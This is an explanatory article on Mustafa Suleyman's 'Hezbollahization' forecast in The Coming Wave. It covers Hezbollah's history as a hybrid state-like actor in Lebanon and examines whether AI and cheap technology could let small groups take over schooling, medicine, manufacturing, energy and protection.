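# Hezbollah as Mustafa Suleyman's model for how AI could fragment state power

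## What The Coming Wave says about Hezbollah

Hezbollah, whose name means "Party of God", is a Lebanese Shia organisation. It holds seats in parliament, runs clinics and schools, and has for decades kept an armed force that answers to its own leaders and not to the Lebanese government. It entered the debate about artificial intelligence through one chapter of *The Coming Wave*, which uses it to illustrate political life in a world where cheap technology lets small groups do the work of states. The book calls the spread of such groups "Hezbollahization".

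The authors are Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher based in Britain. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), start from a claim about history: almost every important technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads far beyond the people who first had it. They expect AI to do the same, along with synthetic biology, which is the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones. "Containment" is their word for the ability to monitor, limit or shut down a technology. They doubt that anyone can contain these two, and they think humanity has to manage it anyway. (The book is in the first person, and the "I" is Suleyman's.)

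The Coming Wave discusses Hezbollah late in its argument, in Part III, which covers politics. This part describes two stages of trouble. First, states that are already struggling take a series of shocks: new forms of violence, floods of misinformation, lost jobs and catastrophic accidents. Larger shifts in who holds power come later. Chapter 11, "The Future of Nations", covers these shifts and uses Hezbollah as an example of power moving away from the state. It also forecasts power moving the other way, towards giant companies and strong governments.

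### The state and its bargain

Sovereignty is final authority over a territory and its people. A sovereign government has no superior at home, and other governments deal with it as an equal. Historians often date this arrangement to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. According to a 2020 essay from CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade, the treaty may not deserve its fame, but the "Westphalian" system, in which states are the main actors and others have a secondary role at best, has been the default for centuries. There have always been exceptions, such as the British East India Company and the Jesuits. Groups below the level of the state are now gaining ground, according to the essay, mostly at the edges of the system and against weak governments.

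The usual definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who in a 1919 lecture described it as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Armed robbers and private security guards don't threaten this monopoly, because robbers have no accepted right to use violence and guards have one only because the state allows it. An armed group does threaten it when a large part of the population accepts the group's right to fight, whatever the government thinks.

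Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a contract between citizens and the nation-state, which they call the grand bargain. Citizens give the state a monopoly on the right to use force. In return, they expect it to "preserve order and provide public services", and to use new technologies while limiting their harm. A state can therefore lose its role in the bargain when another group fields an army or runs hospitals. Hezbollah is a useful example because it has done both.

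Political scientists use the term "hybrid actor" for a group that works both inside state institutions, such as parliament and cabinet, and outside them, with its own army, courts or welfare. *How Hezbollah holds sway over the Lebanese state* (Khatib, 2021) applies the term to Hezbollah. According to Khatib, the Lebanese state accepted the group's arms as a supporting contribution to national defence, and Hezbollah gained "power without responsibility". It could exercise public authority alongside the state, in competition or collaboration with it.

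Khatib is less happy with the better-known label, "state within a state", which means an organisation that performs state functions for part of a country's people while the official state still exists. She objects that Hezbollah can now influence and control the Lebanese state from within its institutions as well as from outside. The distinction affects the forecast, because a state within a state could in principle survive the official state's disappearance, while a hybrid actor draws part of its power from the official state and so needs it to exist. A world full of hybrid actors would therefore still have states, though rather hollow ones.

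### The argument in chapter 11

The passage is short, and its reasoning runs quickly from Lebanon to the future of everyone else. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

1. Hezbollah does much of what a state does. It has its own fighting force, takes part in elections and government, and provides services such as schooling and health care to the people who live under its influence.
2. This makes it both state and non-state. It operates within Lebanon's official institutions and also apart from them, and neither half of the description is complete without the other.
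3. Groups like this are rare today. Education, medicine, energy and defence have depended on very large systems of money and administration, and nation-states have been the bodies with the scale to run them. A community that cut itself off would ordinarily have to live much worse.
4. Technology could remove that handicap. If AI, robots, biotechnology and cheap clean energy let a small community teach its children, treat its sick, make its goods and power its homes, then living apart from the state's systems would no longer cost so much.
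5. Many more groups could then take over parts of what states do. They need not be militias. A religious community, a political movement, a company or a very rich individual might find it worth trying. This is Hezbollahization: state power splinters among groups that provide their own services and protection.
6. The order that results would be "neo-medieval". Instead of a map divided neatly into sovereign countries, there would be a patchwork of small and very different polities with overlapping claims on people's loyalty, somewhat as in Europe before the nation-state.

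Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, described an earlier version of the last idea in the 1970s. He wrote about a possible "new medievalism", a system where no single authority is supreme over a territory and people owe loyalty to several at once. Chapter 11 adds modern weapons to this system and compares it to the city-states of northern Italy, which produced the Renaissance and also fought each other constantly.

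Steps 1 and 2 are claims about Lebanon that the historical record can settle. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which treats scale as the reason organisations like Hezbollah are rare. If that is right, a steep fall in the cost of running a school or a power supply ought to produce more of them. But they might be rare for other reasons. Governments tend to attack a rival army long before it can open hospitals. Few armed groups find a patron state, a foreign government willing to fund, arm and train them for decades, as Iran has done for Hezbollah. Cheap solar panels and a good AI tutor don't obviously help a group survive those attacks or find a patron.

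Hezbollah itself is not evidence for step 4 either, because it built its institutions from the 1980s onwards without any of the technologies in question. The case illustrates the outcome but leaves open whether technology leads groups to it.

The book's opening chapter raises two separate worries about small groups. One is that the new technologies will arm "a diverse array of bad actors" who cause disruption or catastrophe. The other is that they will let groups and movements live outside the usual social structures. A lone attacker with an engineered virus would fit only the first worry, since such a person governs nobody, while a peaceful commune with its own clinic and power supply would fit only the second. Hezbollah fits both because it has rockets and runs schools. That makes it a vivid but slightly misleading example, since the argument in chapter 11 is mainly about the second worry.

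### An older word with a new use

The word "Hezbollahisation" was in print before the book, with a different meaning. In December 2018, shortly after the two sides in Yemen's civil war agreed a ceasefire in Sweden, Julie Lenarz of The Israel Project, an American advocacy group, warned in a magazine article of the "Hezbollahisation" of that war. According to *TIP Senior Fellow*, The Tower's news report on her article, Lenarz feared that the Houthis, the rebel movement backed by Iran, would become in Yemen what Hezbollah was in Lebanon. She pointed to Iranian money, training and ballistic missile technology, and to the Houthis' habit of embedding themselves among civilians. She wanted Western governments to consider listing the movement as a terrorist organisation before Iran could "carve out a state within the state".

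War on the Rocks' *Mini-Hizballahs, Revolutionary Guard Knock-Offs, and the Future of Iran’s Militant Proxies* (2017) had already made a similar comparison for the Shia militias that helped fight the Islamic State in Iraq. A commander of one of them, Kata'ib Hizballah, had told Iranian state media that American troops would become targets if they stayed in the country after that fight. He showed little fear of what the Iraqi government might say, and the article asked who was really in charge there.

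The Coming Wave changes the word's meaning as well as its spelling. In the older usage, a patron state drives the process. Iran finds a local militia, equips it, and gains influence over a neighbour's politics. In the book's usage, the falling price of technology drives it, and no foreign sponsor is required. Lenarz also used the word for the Houthis, even though she thought them "utterly incapable and uninterested in governing" the areas they held. A movement like that would hardly count under the book's definition, which treats providing public services as half of what makes a group state-like.

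When the word appears in writing about Yemen or Iraq, the subject is Iranian foreign policy, so it doesn't support the AI forecast. If anything, these older cases suggest a rival explanation for how such groups form.

### What the authors predict, and whether they want it

*The Coming Wave* presents Hezbollahization as a possibility, but it predicts some other changes outright. In chapter 1, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the wave will force shifts in power, "both centralizing and decentralizing at the same time", and that it will strengthen groups that want to live outside traditional structures. Chapter 11 describes Hezbollahization in terms of what technology could make plausible and what it might set off.

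Suleyman is also vague about when the political shifts would happen. He wrote in 2023 that AI looked set to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years, but in chapter 1 he says only that the political shifts lie further out than the early shocks. This makes the passage hard to refute, since even a decade without a second Hezbollah would be consistent with it.

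In a review for an American air force journal, Worley describes *The Coming Wave* as claiming only that advances in AI could redistribute wealth and power and upset the existing order "in favor of small nation-states and nonstate actors". Hezbollahization concerns only the nonstate actors, because sovereignty fragments only when the gains go to groups inside a state's borders. If Singapore or Estonia gained on the great powers, the world would still consist of sovereign states, each with its monopoly on force intact.

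On the whole, *The Coming Wave* presents this fragmentation as unwelcome. In chapter 1, Suleyman asks how "the safeguards and affordances of the democratic nation-state" can survive if nobody contains the new technologies, and answers that no one has a plan. He calls the outcome "a future that none of us want" and says he fears it is increasingly likely. He is speaking there of uncontained technology in general, not of Hezbollah, but fragmentation is one of the results he has in mind. The Italian comparison in chapter 11 allows that a patchwork of small polities might be inventive, but it gives at least as much space to the wars.

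Suleyman and Bhaskar are also alarmed because they regard the nation-state as the most important actor in containing technology. If power shifts to hundreds of self-sufficient groups, the state weakens just as the technology becomes most widely available. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review also titled *The Coming Wave* for the US military's *Joint Force Quarterly*, likewise read the book as arguing that reinforcing the nation-state is the best hope of containment. They disagree because they think no single state can contain technologies that almost anyone will be able to use, and that states will have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate.

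*The Coming Wave*'s select bibliography includes two books that are much more enthusiastic than it is about life after the nation-state. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg expected information technology to free talented and wealthy people from their governments. Balaji Srinivasan's *The Network State* (2022) proposes online communities that acquire land and seek diplomatic recognition. Chapter 11 of *The Coming Wave* warns about much of what these writers welcome.

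None of the more than one hundred titles on the same list is about Hezbollah or Lebanon. The list is only a selection, and the book has separate endnotes, so the omission proves little about how much the authors knew. But it is consistent with how they use Hezbollah, as an example to help readers picture a forecast about technology.

In more recent public remarks, Suleyman still expects AI to be cheap and still wants a strong role for government. In a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg, he said that he expected "massive competitive forces" to push down the cost of using AI and that digital goods can spread around the world extremely quickly. He focused on the dangers of AI systems that set their own goals, improve their own code or act autonomously, and he wanted audits, more transparency and more government involvement to address them.

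## How Hezbollah came to act as a state in Lebanon

Chapter 11 describes Hezbollah as fighting, governing and providing services much as a state does. That was a fair description when the book came out in 2023. That October, the day after Hamas attacked Israel, Hezbollah began firing across Israel's northern border. It has since lost most of its senior commanders and its supply route through Syria, and the Lebanese government no longer consents to Hezbollah having an army, but the group still has fighters, ministers and a large following.

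### Why Lebanon had room for it

Lebanon divides political offices among its religious communities. Half of the 128 seats in parliament go to Christians and half to Muslims, with fixed quotas for eleven sects within the two halves. Shia Muslims fared badly under this system. By the 1970s they held about a fifth of public posts, according to Manara Magazine's *Back to the Beginning?* (2026). Their share of the population is uncertain because Lebanon last held a census in 1932, but estimates from 2008 put it at 25 to 35 per cent. The Sunni and Christian elites who ran the country had little interest in the Shia regions, mainly the south and the Bekaa Valley in the east.

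Musa al-Sadr, a Shia cleric, tried to change this and in the 1970s founded a militia called Amal. Civil war broke out in 1975. Palestinian groups were using southern Lebanon to attack Israel, and the Shia who lived there suffered most from the Israeli reprisals. In June 1982 Israel invaded to drive these groups out, and its army reached Beirut.

Militant Shia networks existed before the invasion, but it gave them an enemy on Lebanese soil and led Iran to intervene. Syria, which had its own troops in the country, let Iran station 1,500 Revolutionary Guards in the Bekaa, where they recruited and trained fighters. A council of three Lebanese and two Iranians oversaw the groups that became Hezbollah.

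When the civil war ended in 1990, the other militias disbanded, but Hezbollah kept the independent army it had started with Iranian money and training. Blanford explains in *The Hezbollah Paradox* (2021) that Syria, by then the dominant power in Lebanon, allowed this because it wanted a way to put pressure on Israel. The official reason was resistance to the Israeli occupation of the south, which lasted until 2000.

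### Schools and clinics

Hezbollah's welfare work is less unusual than it looks from abroad, because religious communities in Lebanon have looked after their own members since Ottoman times. Cammett and Issar, in *Bricks and Mortar Clientelism* (2010), found that the state ran only about 5 of 160 hospitals in 2006 and about a tenth of the roughly 453 registered clinics. It ran half of the schools in 2005 (1,399 of 2,792), and it also helped pay for care and teaching at institutions it did not run.

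The two researchers then mapped these institutions by owner, including 57 Hezbollah schools, hospitals and clinics, compared with 483 Christian ones. They left out more than 200 health institutions whose affiliation they could not establish, so the true figures are higher. Unlike the many other Lebanese groups that run clinics, Hezbollah also has an army.

Lebanese parties say they don't record the religion of the people they help, so Cammett and Issar used the locations of the parties' welfare institutions to infer who benefits. The median Hezbollah institution stood in an area that was more than 98 per cent Shia. The average was 77 per cent, because some of Hezbollah's 57 institutions were in mixed districts. The median institution of the Future Movement, the main Sunni party of the time, stood in an area that was only about 58 per cent Sunni.

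Cammett and Issar attribute the difference to what each party needed from its supporters. A party that mainly wants votes has a reason to court people from other sects, since Lebanese voters choose candidates from every sect with a seat in their district. Hezbollah also needed street protesters and men willing to die, and both come from a smaller, more committed group. Parties with militias give their most generous help to fighters and their families.

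According to Melani Cammett's 2014 article for Good Authority, *How Hezbollah helps (and what it gets out of it)*, Hezbollah's aid went mostly to core supporters in the early years, widened after the mid-2000s when the group wanted ministries, and reportedly narrowed again once it was sending men to fight in Syria. Cammett rates the services highly, partly because of school test scores, and attributes their quality more to discipline and hierarchy than to faith. She is less sure how much loyalty the services win. Over half of the voters in a 2001 national poll named a candidate's social services as one of their two main reasons for choosing that candidate, but Cammett says her research on recipients is much less systematic than her work on providers.

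The schools also serve the army. Blanford describes boys who attend Hezbollah's schools, spend their holidays at its scout camps and are ready to enlist at eighteen. He thinks nearly everything Hezbollah does outside the battlefield, including running clinics, holding seats in parliament and forming political alliances, is meant to protect its freedom to keep an army and decide when to use it. Cammett gives more weight to charity and ideas of social justice. Both could be right, since people in the organisation may have different motives.

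### Rebuilding and lending

The 2006 war with Israel killed some 1,200 Lebanese civilians and caused billions of dollars in damage. Afterwards, many Lebanese thought Hezbollah paid compensation faster and more generously than the government did, according to Brookings' *Lebanon between war and statehood* (2026). The state's own channels for such money included the Council for the South, which the same analysis calls notoriously corrupt.

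Hezbollah also has a lender, Al-Qard al-Hassan, whose name means "the good loan". It makes interest-free loans, often secured by gold, mostly to people in Shia areas. Lebanon's commercial banks restricted access to dollar accounts after the financial crash of 2019, which gave people another reason to use Al-Qard al-Hassan.

### The army

In the 1990s Hezbollah fought the Israeli occupation with a few hundred men. Blanford put its strength in 2021 at more than 30,000 trained fighters, with up to 150,000 rockets and missiles by Israel's estimate. *Hezbollah's Collapse Is Lebanon's Opportunity* (Kishore, 2025) puts the number of fighters at about 40,000 on the eve of the war that began in October 2023.

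The Lebanese army could not compete with Hezbollah. Its recruits took second jobs to feed their families, and its officers feared that fighting the group would split the ranks along sectarian lines. The United States trained and equipped the army but, because Israel objected, withheld the heavier weapons that might have matched Hezbollah's.

Public acceptance of this second army rose and fell. In 1996, during an Israeli bombardment, Hezbollah collectors could drive through a middle-class Christian district of Beirut and collect handfuls of cash. After Israel left in 2000, the case for a separate army became harder to make. In August 2021, Druze villagers in the south-east stopped a Hezbollah rocket launcher on the road and beat its crew. If a monopoly on legitimate force depends on public acceptance, Hezbollah's claim to share in it was by then accepted mainly among the Shia, and Blanford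 saw support declining even there.

### Seats in parliament and cabinet

Hezbollah's leaders disagreed about whether to stand in the 1992 election, since they had rejected Lebanon's whole political system. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, decided that they should, and Hezbollah won eight seats. It stayed out of the cabinet for the next thirteen years because Syria protected its weapons and it did not need ministries.

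In 2005 a truck bomb killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, and mass protests forced Syria to withdraw from Lebanon. Within months Hezbollah had allied with its old rival Amal and taken its first ministry, energy. In Lebanon's sectarian system, the alliance between the two main Shia parties made any attempt to disarm Hezbollah look like an attack on the Shia as a community.

In 2008 the government tried to investigate Hezbollah's private telephone network and dismiss the security chief at Beirut airport, who was friendly to Hezbollah. Hezbollah sent fighters into west Beirut, and a week of clashes killed more than a hundred people. The settlement gave Hezbollah and its allies enough cabinet seats to block government decisions. From 2014 they also kept parliament from electing a president for two and a half years by boycotting sessions until their candidate, Michel Aoun, was certain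 to win.

A hybrid actor like Hezbollah needs both weapons and political power. In the 2008 fighting, its weapons protected its position in the state when votes and ministries didn't. In ordinary years, its ministers and allies could stop most threats to those weapons before any fighting started.

### Where the money comes from

Hezbollah publishes no accounts, and most dollar figures for its funding come from the US Treasury, which is trying to cut that funding off. According to S&P Global, the Treasury said in November 2025 that the Quds Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had sent Hezbollah more than $1 billion since January. In an August 2026 statement, which appears in Iran Watch's *U.S. Sanctions Smuggling Network for Qods Force and Hizballah* (2026), the Treasury described couriers on commercial flights who had moved hundreds of millions of dollars between the Quds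 Force and Hezbollah.

Hezbollah also earns its own money. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Targets Hizballah Finance Team Sanctions Evasion Network* describes commercial projects, front companies and oil smuggling. It attributes "millions of dollars" to the front companies, much less than the Iranian transfers. The Quds Force is often involved in the same businesses, so Iranian aid and Hezbollah's own income are hard to separate.

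New recruits earned about $600 a month in 2021, according to Blanford. At that rate, 30,000 fighters would cost around $216 million a year, not counting weapons or medical staff. A community without a patron state would struggle to raise that much, especially in Lebanon, where some salaries lost 90 per cent of their value in the two years to 2021.

### Two wars and a ban

For almost a year after October 2023, Hezbollah and Israel fought a limited war across the border. In September 2024 Israel set off explosives it had hidden in Hezbollah's communication devices, injuring some 3,000 of its members. Within days Israel also killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the group for three decades. It then invaded the south, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire in late November. Nasrallah's successor, Naim Qassem, later admitted to nearly 5,000 dead and 13,000 wounded, a total equal to 45 per cent of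 the 40,000 fighters in Kishore's estimate. Israel also destroyed about four-fifths of Hezbollah's rockets.

Hezbollah lost its overland route for Iranian missiles when Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024. Cohen (2026) writes in *Whither Hezbollah?* that the loss turned Hezbollah from a regional force into an isolated local militia, unable to replace its most advanced weapons.

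A new Lebanese president and government took office in early 2025 without needing Hezbollah's approval. The president, Joseph Aoun, was not an ally of Hezbollah, unlike Michel Aoun. He and his prime minister, Nawaf Salam, dropped the slogan "Army, People, Resistance", which earlier governments had used to endorse Hezbollah's separate army. In August 2025 the cabinet resolved that only the state should hold arms. The army said that disarming Hezbollah could take up to 15 months, and its commander signalled that he would avoid direct confrontation.

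Before those 15 months were up, Hezbollah was at war again. American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in February 2026, and Hezbollah joined the fighting on Iran's side. On 2 March the Lebanese government declared Hezbollah's military activities illegal. Israel invaded again and occupied a large area of the south. The two wars together drove more than a million Shia from their homes.

In June an American-brokered agreement between Israel and Lebanon tied Israel's withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament. In October, Ditz (2026) reported in *Hezbollah Leader Insists on Right to Resist Israeli Occupation, Rejects Disarmament* that Qassem said the summer's agreements had "no legitimacy". Qassem still wanted the Lebanese army to deploy in the far south once Israel had left. In November he ruled out even discussing a state monopoly on arms while the occupation lasts, according to *Sheikh Qassem*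 (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

The ban had little effect at first, and Brookings described it in June as unenforced. On 5 October, the authorities seized a truckload of Hezbollah's explosives on a mountain road east of Beirut. Ya Libnan's *Hezbollah protests in Beirut against referral of explosives case to Judicial Council* (2026) notes that the group had moved weapons freely through parts of the country for decades. Hezbollah admitted the explosives were its own and said they were for use against Israeli troops. On 1 December, the cabinet referred the case of 13 accused smugglers to the Judicial Council, the court for crimes against national security. Homsi's *Why are Hezbollah supporters protesting in Lebanon and what is at stake?* (2026) calls the referral unprecedented and a threat to the group's rearmament.

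Supporters blocked roads in Beirut with burning tyres that night and in the days that followed. Hezbollah called a nationwide "day of rage" for Friday 4 December. A senior official, Wafiq Safa, told the crowd in Beirut that the government would never manage to disarm the group, according to al Kerdi, Waked and Bassam's *Anti-government protesters gather across Lebanon in 'day of rage' called by Hezbollah* (2026). The next day Qassem announced an open-ended political campaign. In the speech, quoted in Naharnet's *Qassem vows to continue protests against government decisions* (2026), he accused the authorities of criminalising Hezbollah's schools and social institutions along with its weapons. He also promised "peaceful, political and popular means" and said he had no intention of clashing with the army.

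So far in 2026, Hezbollah has responded to the prosecution of its arms smugglers with roadblocks, stones and fireworks, a milder response than in 2008, when it sent gunmen into the capital over a threat to its telephone lines. It may be short of fighters, or reluctant to start a civil war while Israel occupies the south. Qassem has been deliberately vague about his next steps.

### What has survived

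Hezbollah's army is smaller but still exists. Kishore cites 2025 estimates of around 75,000 people, including reservists, and 20,000 to 25,000 rockets and missiles. Hezbollah also builds drones inside Lebanon, which partly makes up for the loss of the Syrian route. It used them against Israeli soldiers in 2026.

Hezbollah's political position has weakened more than its number of seats suggests. Kishore counted five of 24 cabinet posts for Hezbollah and its allies in 2025, too few to stop the disarmament decision, and several old allies had sided with the government. He also reported that ministers from Hezbollah and Amal had resigned in protest, but ministers from both parties attended the cabinet meeting of 1 December 2026 and could not prevent the referral. Hezbollah remains strong locally, and it dominated the municipal elections in the south in May 2025.

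Hezbollah's welfare provision has suffered badly. By September 2025 the group was reported to have stopped paying its fighters and helping its wounded. Cohen describes enormous losses at the Martyrs' Foundation, one of its main welfare bodies, and at its lender, Al-Qard al-Hassan. The Lebanese authorities have placed tight restrictions on the lender, but its officials seem to have got round some of them. According to the US Treasury, they set up a gold-trading company called Jood and put most of its branches in or near the lender's own. Naharnet's *US sanctions gold exchange firm, individuals and entities over alleged Hezbollah ties* reports that Jood has a licence from the Lebanese government, which fits the idea of Hezbollah as a hybrid actor.

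Reconstruction is where Hezbollah has fallen furthest short of its earlier record. There is far more destruction than in 2006 and far less money to repair it. Residents of Tyre and Nabatieh, two large Shia cities in the south, have publicly called for an end to armed groups.

Analysts disagree about how much this matters. Kishore wrote of a "military collapse" and a rare chance for the state six months before Hezbollah went to war again. Manara Magazine's analysis lists much the same losses but concludes that the organisation's basic character hasn't changed. Kishore and Cohen do agree that the Israeli occupation gives Hezbollah its best argument for staying armed.

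They also differ over what sustains Hezbollah. Blanford thought in 2021 that Shia support mattered more to its survival than Iranian money. The Brookings analysis recommends that the Lebanese state win over that support by providing the services itself, but it also warns that Iran will use any sanctions relief to refill Hezbollah's accounts. Kishore thought Iran was too battered in 2025 to pay for a recovery. The Treasury's figure of more than $1 billion, published two months after his article, suggests he was wrong. If the figure is roughly right, Hezbollah has never had to manage without Iran's support, and nobody knows how much of its state-like role would remain if it did.

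## How AI is supposed to let small groups replace the state

Iran has paid for much of Hezbollah's activity since the 1980s. If Suleyman's argument in chapter 11 is right, later groups might not need such a sponsor, because machines would do a lot of the work that now takes money and staff.

The argument holds only if technology helps small providers more than large ones. Cheap tools would not be enough, because governments can buy them too. An AI tutor that halves the cost of teaching a child halves it for the education ministry as well as for a breakaway community.

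### Fixed costs and small populations

Large providers have an advantage when a service has a high fixed cost, meaning a cost that the provider pays once however many people it serves. Writing a curriculum is an example, and so is building a payments system. If F is the fixed cost, n the number of people served and c the cost of serving each one, then:

cost per head = F/n + c

The figures below are illustrative. They show what each person pays towards the fixed cost of a service before and after AI cuts that cost to a tenth.

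| Fixed cost | Group of 100,000 | State of 5 million | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500 | $10 | $490 |
| $5 million | $50 | $1 | $49 |

In the second row, members of the small group still pay $49 more than citizens of the state, but plenty of people would pay that much extra for a school or clinic run by their own group.

A fall in c instead leaves the dollar gap between the group and the state unchanged and widens it in proportion. If F stays at $50 million while c drops from $1,000 a head to $500, the group's total cost per head falls from $1,500 to $1,000 and the state's from $1,010 to $510. The gap is still $490, but the group goes from paying about 50% more than the state to paying nearly twice as much.

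A group that badly wants to leave may not care what the state pays, though. If its members can raise $1,200 each, they can afford the service once its price falls from $1,500 a head to $1,000. A lower price alone can therefore make independence possible for people with a strong religious or political reason to want it, but it doesn't make independence attractive to anyone else.

A small group can also rent access to an AI model. The developer pays to train the model and spreads that cost over customers around the world, so a village and a ministry can pay the same price per question. The village then depends on a company that can cut off its access.

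### The models a small group can get

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, removes most of that dependence. Suleyman warned in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that small groups would probably gain "state-like powers" if developers kept releasing every new generation of frontier models openly. He was talking about models a hundred to ten thousand times beyond those available then.

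Open releases have stayed close to the frontier since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score that the best public model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months.

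Downloading a model spares a group the cost of training one, which was reportedly $4.6 million for an earlier Moonshot model, but the group still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page, and they take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Willison (2025) noted on his blog that in November 2025 a developer ran a model with one trillion parameters on two high-end desktop Macs. It produced about 15 tokens, or fragments of words, per second, which would be fast enough to answer one person's questions but too slow for a whole school.

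Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leading model on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common difficulties with using open models were the cost of computing (27 per cent), security and compliance (26 per cent) and maintenance (24 per cent). A group that wants its own AI still needs a few people who know how to maintain it.

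### Administration and teaching

Setting up a school or hospital takes a lot of planning and paperwork, and the book claims AI assistants will be able to do most of it. Administration is probably where AI cuts fixed costs the most. A welfare body needs software for its records, payroll and payments whether it serves a thousand families or a million, and AI is now good at writing software. Kimi K3, the predecessor of today's leading open-weight model, reached the top of a public leaderboard where developers vote on website code without knowing which model wrote it.

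AI can't yet run an office unattended. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet replace its staff. Much of the work in a small welfare office is more routine than these tasks. But someone still has to raise the money, decide which families get help and notice when a cashier is stealing, and the families have to accept those decisions.

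Teaching has fixed costs. A school with six physics pupils needs a physics teacher as much as a school with sixty, and pays the same salary. An AI tutor could cover the subjects that a small school can't staff, write its textbooks and mark its homework. Small communities would gain more from this than a ministry that already has enough pupils to keep its teachers busy.

Young children still need a building and adults to look after them, and the cost of both rises with the number of children. Older children need qualifications, and although a community can use AI to write its own exams in an afternoon, it can't make employers and universities recognise them.

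### Medicine

In chapter 11's scenario, communities also treat their own sick. Utah is running two pilots in which AI does part of a doctor's job, but both depend heavily on the state and on physicians.

In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if it keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. The AI may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle addictive drugs.

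About three months into Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. Results from the first five months suggested that the AI generally agreed with the doctors, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

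The other pilot, by Nolla Health, began in October 2026 and lets AI write a patient's first prescription. It covers only drugs applied to the skin for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay a $4.99 subscription, upload photographs of their faces and check in every week. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and for roughly the next 500 afterwards. Oversight then loosens further. Patients who don't improve see one of Nolla's clinicians.

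A community that had stopped obeying its government would not need permission for any of this and could let an open-weight model prescribe any drug. Utah's caution therefore reflects the law more than the limits of the technology. But the community would still need a pharmacy willing to fill the prescriptions, a manufacturer willing to sell it the drugs, and doctors for the patients the software can't help, so much of what the state and the physicians supply in these pilots would be hard to replace.

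AI does lower one fixed cost in medicine. A town of 5,000 can't keep a dermatologist busy, and if software handles the simple cases, the town may not have to employ one. A hospital's buildings, scanners, operating theatres and nurses still cost as much as before. Lebanon's history also suggests that the scale of a hospital was never much of an obstacle, since groups outside the state ran nearly all of the country's hospitals long before AI could help them.

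### Manufacturing

The book claims that robots and AI could let a community make its own goods. Factories favour long production runs partly because teaching a robot a new job is a fixed cost. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes the usual method, in which a person guides the robot through the task hundreds of times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. That makes much more sense for a run of a million parts than for a run of fifty.

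General-purpose language models may reduce this cost. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November test in which each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the runner-up in 43. Astra took a part from a conveyor and fitted it onto a cart every time. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, but none finished loading a washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

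Real robots are harder to control. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark that uses physical machines. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. If the very fast progress since September continued for another year, the best model would complete nine in ten, each in about three minutes and for about $12. At the slower pace of the past two years, the success rate would reach only about a quarter.

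Even under the faster forecast, a community would still need robots, machine tools and raw materials. A workshop might repair vehicles or make furniture in small batches at a reasonable price. But for medicines, computer chips and solar panels, most of the fixed cost is the plant itself, and an AI that controls robots well does not reduce that cost much. Self-governing communities would still import these products, as most countries do.

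### Energy

Small energy providers have gained a great deal, and AI had little to do with it. Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries each cost roughly a tenth of what they did in 2010. A large power station and a national grid have an enormous fixed cost that only a big population can share, but a village can buy fifty solar panels without paying for a power station first. Large solar farms are still cheaper per unit of power, but the cost disadvantage of being small is far lower than it was.

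The village needs land or roofs for solar panels, money up front, an electrician, and a way to keep the power on through a week of cloud, since batteries sized for one night would run out. AI can help balance supply and demand, but that is a small part of the cost.

Part of this has already happened in Lebanon. When the public electricity supply nearly collapsed in 2021, households and businesses that could afford solar panels put them on their own roofs. This made them less dependent on the state without putting them under anyone else's authority.

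### Protection

Suleyman and Bhaskar use Ukraine as their military example. After Russia invaded in February 2022, a group of software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers attacked Russian vehicles and a supply base with small drones. The episode is good evidence that cheap consumer technology can hurt a conventional army, but weaker evidence for Hezbollahization, because the volunteers were defending their state alongside its army.

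The fixed-cost formula doesn't work well for protection, because the value of an armed force depends on what its rivals have. A clinic still cures people if the government opens a better one nearby, but a militia with cheap new equipment may be no safer than before if the government has bought more of it.

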